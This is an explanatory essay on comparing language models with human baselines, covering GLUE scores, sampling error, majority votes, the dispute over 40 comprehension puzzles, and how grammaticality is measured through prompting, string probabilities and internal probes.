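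People scored 87.1 overall, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for BigBird. They outscored BERT on six of the nine tasks, including WNLI, which consists of recast Winograd schemas, where people scored 95.9% and BERT scored 65.1%.

The most surprising result was on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored higher than people on both accuracy (89.3% to 80.4%) and F1 (72.1 to 59.5).

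A few items suggest why. The key labels "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" as the same question. It labels a question about free university education for Indians in Europe as different from one about free education for Indian students in any country. A reader could defend either answer in both cases. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the original guidelines and found it hard to write instructions that matched the labels. Their workers had 20 examples to infer the key's conventions from, while BERT had 364,000.

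#### Items on which all five people agreed

To see how much unclear labels had lowered the human score, Nangia and Bowman rescored people and BERT on only the items where all five workers agreed. The human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. They reasoned that removing items with unclear guidelines would help people, but would help BERT only if the remaining items were easier, because BERT had already learned the conventions from its training data.

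The wider gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only the items on which people agree favors people even when the guidelines are perfectly clear. The selection removes people's careless errors but leaves in many of BERT's errors. For example, if five people independently answer yes/no items with 80% accuracy each, they will be right on 99.9% of the items on which they all agree.

The frequency of unanimous errors is a better sign that the workers used a different standard from the one behind the answer key. On QQP, their accuracy on unanimous items was only 89.4%, so all five contradicted the key on more than a tenth of them. Independent mistakes would almost never produce so many unanimous errors. BERT still scored higher than the workers on these items, at 92.5%.

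#### BERT with less training data

Nangia and Bowman also retrained BERT on smaller samples, to bring its preparation closer to the workers':

| | Overall GLUE score | QQP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, 20 practice items | 87.1 | 80.4% |
| BERT, full training data | 80.5 | 89.3% |
| BERT, up to 5,000 examples | 75.8 | 82.2% |
| BERT, up to 1,000 examples | 70.7 | 77.8% |
| BERT, up to 500 examples | 68.5 | 75.4% |

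BERT still outscored people on QQP when trained on 5,000 examples, but not when trained on 1,000. Its advantage therefore depended on learning the labels from thousands of examples, so it is weak evidence of who understood the questions better.

Models no longer depend on training examples in this way. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which ChatGPT scored 85.2% on the inference task RTE with no examples of the task. BERT had scored 70.1% after training on about 2,500 examples.

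#### Crowdworkers and linguists

GLUE includes CoLA, so we can compare its crowdworkers with the linguistics students. GLUE scores this task with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for judgments unrelated to the answer key and 100 for perfect agreement. The crowdworkers' vote scored 66.4 and the students' vote scored 71.3. Nangia and Bowman attribute the 4.9-point gap to expertise and take it as a sign that their baseline is conservative.

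Expertise is a plausible explanation, but the two groups also answered different questions. The students judged whether sentences were acceptable, while the crowdworkers judged whether a native speaker had spoken them. The groups also saw different samples, and the students judged only 200 sentences. The size of the gap is uncertain too, since *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019) lists 76.1 for the same students' vote. The students' individual average was 69.7, which is still higher than the score for five crowdworkers voting together.

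### Sampling error and paired comparison

A score on a sample of items estimates the score on all such items. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independently drawn items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

People scored 89.0% on 100 BoolQ items, with a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or 3.1 points, which gives the six-point margin mentioned earlier. The best 2023 system answered all 3,245 items, so its score of 92.4% has a margin of only 0.9 points. The system's 3.4-point lead over people has a margin of 6.2 points, so the data are compatible with a range from a human lead of almost 3 points to a model lead of almost 10. People would have had to answer about 350 items for the margin on that lead to shrink to 3.4 points.

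Collecting more answers per item does not make up for having too few items. If five people each answer the same 100 items and average 80%, treating the results as 500 separate answers gives a standard error of 1.8 points. If all five tend to miss the same items, the true standard error is closer to 4 points. Researchers correct for this with clustered standard errors, which treat answers to the same item as related. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones, and that most researchers report model scores without error bars.

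#### Testing both on the same items

Giving people and the model the same items removes some of this uncertainty. If the sample is unusually easy, both score higher, and subtracting one score from the other largely cancels the effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models, and it works equally well for comparing a model with a human baseline.

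Suppose that people and a model answer the same 500 items, with these results:

- both right on 430
- only the people right on 15
- only the model right on 30
- both wrong on 25

People score 89% and the model 92%. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives the 3-point difference a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the model's lead could be chance. The paired analysis uses only the 45 items on which one side was right and the other wrong, and its margin is 2.6 points, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. With only 100 items in the same proportions, even the paired analysis could not rule out chance, because the split would be 3 to 6, and nine coin tosses come out at least that uneven about half the time.

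Pairing helps more when researchers also reduce the randomness in each answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where averaging over repeated answers cuts the paired standard error from about 4 points to 1 or 2. The equivalent for people is to have several answer each item and average their marks.

None of these margins accounts for errors in the answer key. Annotators who reviewed BoolQ questions for *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) marked 13% as unanswerable, although the original key gave a yes or no for each. A larger sample would only measure agreement with that key more precisely.

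### Comparing a model with a majority vote

If five people answer ten items and each misses a different two, everyone scores 80% but the majority vote scores 100%. A model that scores 90% would then fall below the majority-vote baseline despite doing better than all five people. The baseline takes the most common answer to each item, and different people can make up the majority each time, so it can score higher than any individual.

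How people's answers are combined matters most when the claim is about people as individuals. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), readers guessed ratings of how a writer had appraised an emotional event. The average reader's error was 1.57, and a five-person vote reduced it to 0.99. GPT-4, a model since superseded, had an error of 1.12 when the researchers pooled several of its guesses, so it did better than a typical reader but worse than five readers together. Which comparison a company needs depends on whether the model would replace one annotator or five people working on each item.

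There are still good reasons to use a vote. It removes many careless slips, so it may come closer to what an attentive reader would answer. It is also usually the harder standard to beat, which makes it suitable for testing a claim that a model outperforms people. Many answer keys are themselves majority votes, so a second group's vote shows how well the key can be reproduced. Warstadt and colleagues used their students' vote partly to check this.

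A vote is a poor choice for testing whether a model is human-like, because it discards the label distribution.

Researchers who combine people's answers by vote should also consider doing so for the model's. *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* reports both votes for CoLA. Voting raised the students' score from 69.7 to 76.1, but a vote among separately trained copies of BERT raised its score only from 58.2 to 60.1. The students' lead was therefore 11.5 points when individuals were compared and 16 points when votes were compared. The copies of BERT started from the same pretrained model, so they probably shared more of their errors than the students did.

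The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers choose how to summarize human results, but they should justify any summary that is neither the mean nor the same measure they use for the model. Publishing each participant's answers would let readers compute the average, the vote and the spread between the best and worst individuals.

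## Giving people and models the same test

Researchers usually give people and models the same questions in the same words. Even so, the two sides can end up doing different tasks, because much of what affects an answer lies outside the wording:

| Condition | How it can differ when the wording is identical |
|---|---|
| Instructions | People guess what a researcher wants, while a model's answers can change with the role a prompt gives it |
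| Examples | A person gets practice from every question in a session, while a model that gets each question in a new conversation gets none |
| Time | A paid participant wants to finish, while some models write pages of working before they answer |
| Memory of the text | A person can forget a name within seconds, while a model still has every word of a short text |
| Rereading | People can look back only if the text stays on the screen, and they may not bother |
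| Repetition | Someone who sees a question again may suspect that their first answer was wrong |
| Answer format | A person may type one word where a model writes several paragraphs, any of which can contain a mistake |
| Scoring of free answers | A scorer has to decide whether "it's impossible to say" is an error |

Some of these differences favor people and others favor models. In a dispute over 40 short questions, one team concluded that language models lack human-like understanding. A second team asked people the same questions, taking the text away before each one, and found that some of the same models did better than the people.

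### Forty questions about who did what to whom

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, designed a test to be easy for anyone who understands English. One text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." The question is "In this context, did Mary deceive Lucy?", and the answer is yes. The texts use common verbs, contain no negation, and refer to people by name, so readers never have to work out who "she" is. Half of the items name three people and half name five, and the answer is yes for half of each kind.

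The team tested seven models between December 2023 and February 2024: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. Each model answered every item three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use just one word. For the human baseline, 400 native English speakers recruited through Prolific answered 20 items each, also three times. Half of the participants answered in each format. They saw the text and the question on the screen together.

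The repetitions measured stability, the share of items on which all three answers were the same. Tossing a coin for each answer would give a stability of 25%. Falcon, the most stable model, reached 83%, and people almost never changed their answers.

People were right about 90% of the time. Averaged over the two formats, ChatGPT-4 scored 83%, Falcon and Llama 2 scored 66%, Mixtral did no better than chance, and Bard did worse. Together, the seven models did not do significantly better than chance. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models "lack a real understanding of language" and suggested that they have no mechanism for combining the meanings of words according to grammar.

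The group average is a poor measure of ChatGPT-4's performance, since it got about five in six answers right. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared ChatGPT-4 with the best people instead. Of the 400 participants, 51 made no mistakes, while ChatGPT-4 made some. But luck could explain those perfect scores. A person who had a 90% chance of getting each item right, and who gave the same answer whenever an item was repeated, would get all 20 items right 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If all 400 participants were like this, about 49 would have perfect scores. ChatGPT-4 also had twice as many items to answer, in both formats.

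The same instruction can lead people and models to do different tasks. Every participant who was free to write at any length still answered in one word, while the models often wrote long explanations even when the prompt asked for one word. For example, when told that John "read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and asked whether Franck was read to, Gemini listed many possibilities and concluded that it was impossible to tell. The format did not significantly affect people's accuracy, but most models did better when asked for one word. Dentella and colleagues saw the long answers as a further sign that models grasp a prompt only superficially. The long answers may also reflect how developers train chatbots to explain themselves.

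### Taking the text away

Four researchers thought the study had overestimated people and underestimated models. They released their reply as a preprint, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), and then published an expanded version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in the journal *Open Mind*.

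They preregistered their human study, filing their plan before collecting the data. They recruited 120 people on Prolific and asked them to answer each of the original items in one word. Half saw the text and the question on one page, as in the original study. The other half read the text first and then saw the question, with no way to go back.

| Test-taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People in the original study, text visible, each item shown three times | 90% |
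| People in the reply, text visible | 85.2% |
| People in the reply, text gone | 73.0% |
| Falcon, one-word answers from the original study | 76% |
| GPT-4, one-word answers from the original study | 81% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5, tested for the reply | 100% |

Falcon and GPT-4 score between the two new human groups, so whether they beat people depends on whether people could look back. The 12-point difference between the human groups is far too large to be chance, but the models' leads of 3 and 8 points could easily reflect the choice of items. With only 40 items, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points for Falcon's score and about 12 for GPT-4's.

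The newer models, OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), beat people under either condition. Both work through a problem before answering. Contamination might have helped, since Dentella and colleagues had posted their items online and Rakshit and colleagues reused them unchanged. But models of this generation solve much harder problems, so they could probably have beaten people without that help.

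#### Why the two human scores differ with the text visible

People scored almost five points lower in the reply than in the original study, even when they could see the text. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red. They report that the original accuracy figure included these checks, which made up 5% of the trials, although Dentella and colleagues wrote that they had excluded them from the analysis. Even if the checks were included and everyone passed them, removing them would lower an accuracy of 90% only to about 89.5%.

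Repetition may explain more of the gap. People saw each item three times in the original study but only once in the reply. An earlier paper, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), tested whether people and models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It found that people who first answered wrongly mostly switched to the right answer when they saw the sentence again. If the same happened in the original study, the 90% partly reflects second and third attempts. Scoring only people's first answers to each item would test this.

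Rakshit and colleagues deliberately did not repeat questions. The stability of a model's answers depends largely on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. At a temperature of zero, which they used, a model will nearly always repeat its answer. They also inferred from the original replies that the models had not received each question on its own. A model that can see its previous answer may treat a repeated question as a request to correct that answer. People can interpret it the same way, but in an online experiment full of repeated questions they probably realize that the repetition is automatic. Low stability in a model is therefore weak evidence that it failed to understand.

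### Which human condition is the fair one

Rakshit and colleagues consider the condition without rereading the better test of ordinary comprehension. People usually hear a sentence once, and when they read, they go back mainly when they haven't understood something. If the text and question are on one page, a participant can read the question first and then search the text for the right names, which is closer to solving a puzzle. The researchers add that some models' word-by-word predictions track how long people take to read each word when they cannot look back.

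The main objection is that models such as GPT-4 still have the whole text available when they answer, so comparing them with people who can no longer see it gives the models an advantage unrelated to understanding. Someone could follow a text about five people perfectly and then forget who kissed whom before answering, so at least some of the 12-point drop probably reflects memory. The reading-time evidence does not answer this objection, because it concerns how predictable each word is, not how well anyone answers questions afterwards. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge that models can look back, call the choice of condition an interesting question, and report both sets of results.

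Neither condition matches a model's situation exactly. Models such as GPT-4 process text from left to right, so when the question comes after the text, they cannot read the text with the question in mind, as a person with both on the page can. They can still look back at the text once they reach the question. The closest human condition, which neither team tried, would show the text alone and then add the question without removing the text.

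Participants in the original study also answered quickly, taking a median of 13.4 minutes to give about 60 answers, or roughly 13 seconds each. A model that reasons before answering can write out each relationship in the text and check it. To match that, people would need paper, no time pressure and a reason to be careful. The perfect scores from o1-mini and GPT-5 therefore show that these models solve the puzzles more reliably than paid participants working at their own pace, but careful people with paper might do equally well.

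Keeping the text visible is the fairer way to test Dentella and colleagues' claim that models make mistakes that people given the same information would not. Their result holds on that comparison for the models they tested, since people beat all seven in both studies. But the reply weakens what they inferred from it. They described the items as minimally complex, yet people got 15% wrong with the text in view and 27% wrong without it. Nobody would conclude that those people do not understand English, so GPT-4's 19% error rate cannot by itself show that GPT-4 does not.

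### Verbs such as "kiss"

Some of the human errors may not be failures of comprehension. In one item, "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly," and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The gold label is "no" because the text doesn't say anyone kissed her. But people who kiss someone often get a kiss back, and the words "in this context" prompt the reader to think about the situation. Dentella and colleagues recognized that some people would read "kiss" as mutual and answer "yes," but they still counted that answer as wrong.

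In 40% of the items, the action in question is kissing, hugging or greeting. Rakshit and colleagues found that people gave the expected answer significantly less often on these items, both in their own two conditions and in the original data. Bard and Gemini, the weakest of the original models, also did worse on these items. Rakshit and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models are sensitive to the same implications.

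That may be true of people, but the models could have made the same errors for another reason. Dentella, Günther and Leivada found a general tendency to answer "yes" in the models they tested in 2023. A model with that tendency would get the Molly item wrong without inferring anything about kissing. One of the free answers in the dispute also fits poorly with the idea that people and models made the same inference. Mixtral answered that a woman named Mary had been kissed because the text repeatedly described her kissing other people. Goldberg and colleagues described this as a sound justification for an answer that differed from the key. The "yes" is defensible, but most of the explanation confuses kissing someone with being kissed.

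A test can also reward the opposite habit. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, tested 25 models and 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether Paul got the money. In strict logic he might have, since Mary did not rule out other ways to earn it. But people tend to take her to mean that he gets paid only if he mows, so the expected answer is "no." Some models lost points because they followed strict logic.

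A reader who sticks to what the text states would do well on the kissing items and badly on the lawn item. The answer key determines whether such a reader counts as good at comprehension, and participants cannot know which kind of reading counts as correct unless the instructions specify it.

### How free answers are scored

Longer answers need more interpretation. When the models wrote freely, Dentella and colleagues intended to accept any answer that contained no clear error, even if it did not directly give the right response. They did not always apply this rule as one might expect. After reading that Molly saw Mary hugging John and was hugged by Mary, Mixtral replied that there was not enough information to tell whether Molly had hugged John. They marked this wrong because the expected answer was "no." They also marked Falcon wrong for saying that Andrew was laughed at by Molly, which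 is explicit in the text.

Rakshit and colleagues had outsiders check all 840 free answers. They recruited 350 people, excluded 27 who failed an attention check, and had at least five people judge the answers to each puzzle. A score counted as mistaken if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. By this standard, 191 answers (22.7%) originally marked wrong were right, and 54 (6.4%) originally marked right were wrong. Accepting every correction would raise the models' average on free answers by about 16 points.

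The judges are not a perfect standard either. On more than a third of the answers, fewer than 80% of them agreed on a verdict. People often get these puzzles wrong, and a fluent explanation might have persuaded some judges that a wrong answer was right. The original scoring of the Falcon example was plainly an error, but other corrections may reflect more lenient judging.

The rescoring could also help only the models. People had given one-word answers, so nobody could judge whether the reasoning behind their "yes" on a kissing item was acceptable. A fair comparison would ask both people and models for an explanation, or accept a bare "yes" from both.

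A model's open-ended answers can hide its abilities as well as its mistakes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on tests of reasoning about what others think and feel. GPT-4 did badly at recognizing a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realizing it. Follow-up tests indicated that it could make the necessary inference but tended not to commit to a conclusion. Llama 2 appeared to outperform people on the same test, but possibly only because it tended to answer that speakers were unaware. Changing the items so that some speakers did know removed its apparent advantage.

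### Sentences that the key accepts and people reject

Dentella and colleagues introduced their study with another set of examples. GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 had misjudged whether certain sentences were grammatical, according to the researchers' own linguistic analysis. They gave no human judgments for comparison, so Rakshit and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven of the sentences from 1 (completely ungrammatical) to 7 (completely grammatical). The preprint lists the average ratings:

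| Sentence | Answer key | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs dogs dog dogs. | grammatical | 2.08 |
| Fish fishermen catch eat worms. | grammatical | 2.19 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | grammatical | 1.44 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | ungrammatical | 1.71 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | ungrammatical | 4.71 |
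| The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria. | ungrammatical | 3.76 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | ungrammatical | 4.85 |

The first sentence is grammatical because "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow", so the sentence means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Few people see this without help. Rakshit and colleagues set the dividing line at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and found that people contradicted the key on six of the seven sentences. The middle of that scale is 4, however, and with the line there, people agree with the key about the village sentence, which leaves five contradictions.

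These ratings do not prove the answer key wrong. Dentella and colleagues hold that people can process such sentences correctly when they reflect on them, and the survey collected ratings without first explaining the sentences. But the key reflects what a linguist would conclude from the rules of English, so a model whose answers differ from it may still rate these sentences much as ordinary speakers do.

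The same sentences also show how much a model's results can depend on its instructions. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new versions of the sentences, to avoid contamination, and gave them to GPT-4o. When the prompt asked only for grammaticality ratings, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60, though with only seven sentences, a correlation of that size could be chance. When the prompt told the model to answer as a linguist who studies language through its everyday use, the correlation rose to 0.89. When it told the model to answer as an expert in formal syntax and explained what such experts mean by "grammatical," the model matched the key on five of the seven sentences.

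### Later work by the original authors

In their later papers, the original authors do not answer the reply directly, but they still defend their conclusion. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), Dentella, Günther and Leivada maintain that larger models still fall short of people, this time using grammaticality judgments from Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

Günther and Leivada used the 40 comprehension items again with Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*. They tested three models and 40 native speakers in each of 12 languages, again keeping the text visible and showing each item three times. In English, estimated accuracy was 94% for people, 91% for Grok-3, 82% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-V3. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between items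 and participants, so they are not directly comparable with the reply's 85.2%. People did significantly better than the models in 34 of the 36 comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian.

Moskvina and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, so their results do not conflict with GPT-5's perfect score. But the results weaken the original argument about stability. Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine of the 12 languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven, although both were usually less accurate. Moskvina and colleagues attribute the difference in stability partly to temperature settings and to human fatigue and inattention.

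Critics of the reply could object that it applies different standards to people and models, since in one condition people lose the text and models keep it. They could raise the same objection to its finding that Llama 2 always gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative, since nobody can read such probabilities from a person. In a separate exchange about grammaticality, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) had argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that applying different standards to people and models leads to overestimating AI.

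### Choosing conditions to fit the claim

No single set of conditions is fair for every purpose, so researchers need to start from the claim they want to test:

1. Write the claim down, including which people it concerns and what they have available. "GPT-4 answers these questions as well as an adult with the text open" is specific enough to test.
2. Decide which limits are part of the claim. Forgetting belongs in a study of how people follow speech, but it is a nuisance in a study of whether someone can work out who did what.
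3. Remove the other limits for both sides as far as possible. Give people the text, practice and enough time, and give the model clear instructions and room to work.
4. Tell both sides which kind of reading the key rewards, unless their own choice of reading is what the study is about.
5. Use the same answer format and number of attempts for both. Fix the scoring rules in advance, and hide from the scorers whether a person or a model wrote each answer.
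6. If two conditions are defensible, run both and report both scores.

For the 40 questions, different claims lead to different comparisons:

| Claim | Conditions for people | What the existing results show |
|---|---|---|
| A model answers as accurately as someone with the text open | Text visible, no time pressure | People beat GPT-4, while o1-mini and GPT-5 beat people |
| A model answers as accurately as someone who reads the text once | Text gone before the question appears | Falcon and GPT-4 score slightly higher, but on too few items to be sure; o1-mini and GPT-5 are clearly ahead |
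| A model can work out exactly what the text states | Text visible, with instructions to ignore anything merely likely | Neither team gave people these instructions |
| A model interprets the text as people do | Text visible, with no instruction about literal reading and people's own answers as the standard | People and some weaker models do worse on verbs such as "kiss," possibly for different reasons |

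## Choosing what counts as the model's answer

In a grammaticality test, a person's answer is the key they press for "correct" or "incorrect". With a language model, researchers have to decide what to treat as the answer. They can ask the model in words and read its reply, as Dentella and colleagues did with their 40 comprehension questions, or they can compare the probabilities the model gives to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. On the same 80 sentences, two versions of GPT-3 appeared to be guessing under the first method and almost perfect under the second.

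### Asking the model and measuring it

Prompting a model with a question is the method closest to what researchers do with people, and it works with any chatbot. But answering "Is this sentence grammatical?" takes more than knowledge of grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English as well as any other model and still be unable to answer.

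The alternative relies on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and otherwise match as closely as possible. Researchers add up the surprisal of the words in each sentence and count the model as right if the grammatical sentence has the lower total. Here are two pairs with invented values, in bits:

| Sentence | Words before the verb | Verb | Last word | Total |
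|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs by the gate are loud. | 25 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| The dogs by the gate is loud. | 25 | 7 | 8 | 40 |
| The ocelots by the turnstile are drowsy. | 48 | 2 | 12 | 62 |
| The ocelots by the turnstile is drowsy. | 48 | 7 | 12 | 67 |

In both pairs, the verb adds 2 bits if it agrees with its plural subject and 7 bits if it doesn't. The 5-bit difference means the model gives the grammatical sentence 2⁵ = 32 times the probability of the other, so it gets both pairs right. "Ocelots" and "turnstile" are rare words, but they add the same amount to both sentences, so they cancel out.

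### Eighty sentences and two opposite results

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada prompted two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, all now obsolete, with the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covered eight phenomena of English grammar. Each model judged every sentence ten times at its default settings. Eighty people judged the same sentences, with ten people assigned to each phenomenon.

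The models were right 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0% of the time, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time overall, and Davinci3 did so 89.1% of the time. Given its accuracy, Davinci3 must have been right on about 95% of the grammatical sentences but only one in six of the ungrammatical ones. When asked about the same sentence again, the models changed their answer an estimated 22% of the time. People were significantly more accurate and more stable than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, but not on the grammatical ones.

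Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, kept the sentences but changed what counted as the model's answer. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature under test and compared the models' surprisal on the two. Davinci2 and davinci3 now scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding, which nests one clause inside another. People also did badly on center embedding, with 47.1% accuracy.

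The surprisal differences also correlated with people's judgments, at −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more often people judged it grammatical. Some of that correlation arises because people and models both separate the grammatical half of the sentences from the ungrammatical half. Correlations within each half would be better evidence that the models make the same finer distinctions as people.

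Hu and colleagues also repeated the prompting with a change. In the original study, people had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had answered freely. When the models were also told to reply with C or N, davinci3 no longer showed a bias toward "yes", but its accuracy stayed near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study had not tested, scored higher than people.

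### One sentence or two

The original team replied twice, briefly in the same journal (Leivada and colleagues) and at length in *Biolinguistics* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). Their main objection was that people had judged each sentence alone, while the models got credit for ranking two sentences. An English speaker can reject "I eated an apple" without seeing the correct version next to it.

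They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some level of surprisal should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They therefore looked for the single threshold that classified the most sentences correctly. Its accuracy was 60% for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, almost the same as when these models were asked in words. For 13 other models, the best threshold reached between 55% and 61%. If anything, these figures are too high, because the team chose each threshold using the same sentences on which they measured its accuracy.

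The original team also disputed the scoring of the repeated prompts. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues had accepted the final C as an answer. When they counted such replies as errors, the original team found that people again outscored davinci2 and davinci3. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still outscored people, but contamination might have helped them, since the sentences had been online for some time.

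One way to remove the mismatch is to give people and models the same tasks. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, had ChatGPT rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale, and pick the better sentence of a pair. If people do all three tasks too, researchers can compare their answers with the model's on each one.

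#### Why a single threshold is a poor test

The invented example shows how a model can do well on pairs and badly with a threshold. The grammatical sentences total 35 and 62 bits, and their ungrammatical partners total 40 and 67, so any threshold misclassifies at least one of the four. With ten pairs spaced the same way, the best threshold would classify only 11 of the 20 sentences correctly, or 55%, even though the model ranked every pair correctly. The original team's 55% to 61% is therefore compatible with excellent performance on pairs.

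Real models produce the same kind of overlap. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early model. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The first is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Length has a similar effect, since each additional word multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

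Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derive the problem from a simple account of how people produce sentences, in which a speaker usually expresses a message correctly but makes an error with a small probability *ε*. If *K* different errors are possible, a version with one error is about *ε*/*K* times as probable as the correct sentence. With an error rate of 1% and ten possible errors, the correct version is 1,000 times as probable, a difference of about 10 bits. This holds for any message, so the difference appears in every pair. But messages can differ in probability by much more, as with the dog and ocelot sentences in the table, which differ by 27 bits.

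No threshold on raw probability could separate all the grammatical sentences of English from the ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1, so only a finite number of sentences can be more probable than any given ungrammatical one. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and all but a finite number of them must be less probable than, say, "Snails died the old".

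Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the prediction by pooling grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets. They measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one (chance would be 50%). The figure never exceeded 75%, even after corrections for length and word frequency. In matched pairs, the same models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The corrections helped only somewhat, which fits the idea that a sentence's score also depends on its message.

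#### Single judgments inside the model

A failed threshold is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. But people can judge a sentence on its own, and a model's success on pairs does not show that it can too. Two papers from 2026 looked for that ability in the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a sentence.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical single sentences better than the probability the model assigned to them. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as one would expect if it had learned grammar in particular. A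 probe trained only on English also worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested something closer to the threshold that the original team had asked for. They fitted one fixed cutoff to the internal numbers of each of 25 open models, using example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They then used it to judge each sentence separately in BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of English minimal pairs. The cutoff counted as working on a set if it beat a control with shuffled labels by only five points. It worked on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model and 94.0% for the largest, Qwen3-14B. It was generally less accurate than comparing the probabilities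 of the two sentences in each pair.

Li and Kim refitted the cutoff on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones to rule out that it was just measuring probability. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The larger models evidently contain information that could support a judgment of a single sentence, but a probe cannot show that a model uses it when asked a question.

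### When the question hides the ability

Developmental psychologists have long had to deal with tests that underestimate what children know. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it but cannot yet say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, proposed that prompting places similar demands on models, and that these demands lower the performance of smaller models more.

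They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 650 pairs from BLiMP and on the pairs based on the disputed 80 sentences. In the prompted version, they asked which of two sentences was "more grammatically correct" and presented each pair in both orders. Models generally did better when judged by probability than by their answers to the prompt, but this advantage was smaller for larger models.

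The evidence that the advantage shrinks as models grow is weak for grammar. The p-value was 0.046, so a pattern at least this strong would turn up about one time in 22 if size had no effect on the gap. Two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, did not show the pattern because they stayed close to chance under prompting at every size tested. Hu and Frank found clearer evidence when models predicted the last word of a passage (p = 0.005) and when they completed number patterns (p = 0.009). The easier version of the number task let models choose among answers instead of writing one. The effect was not significant on a fourth task, which used trick questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer.

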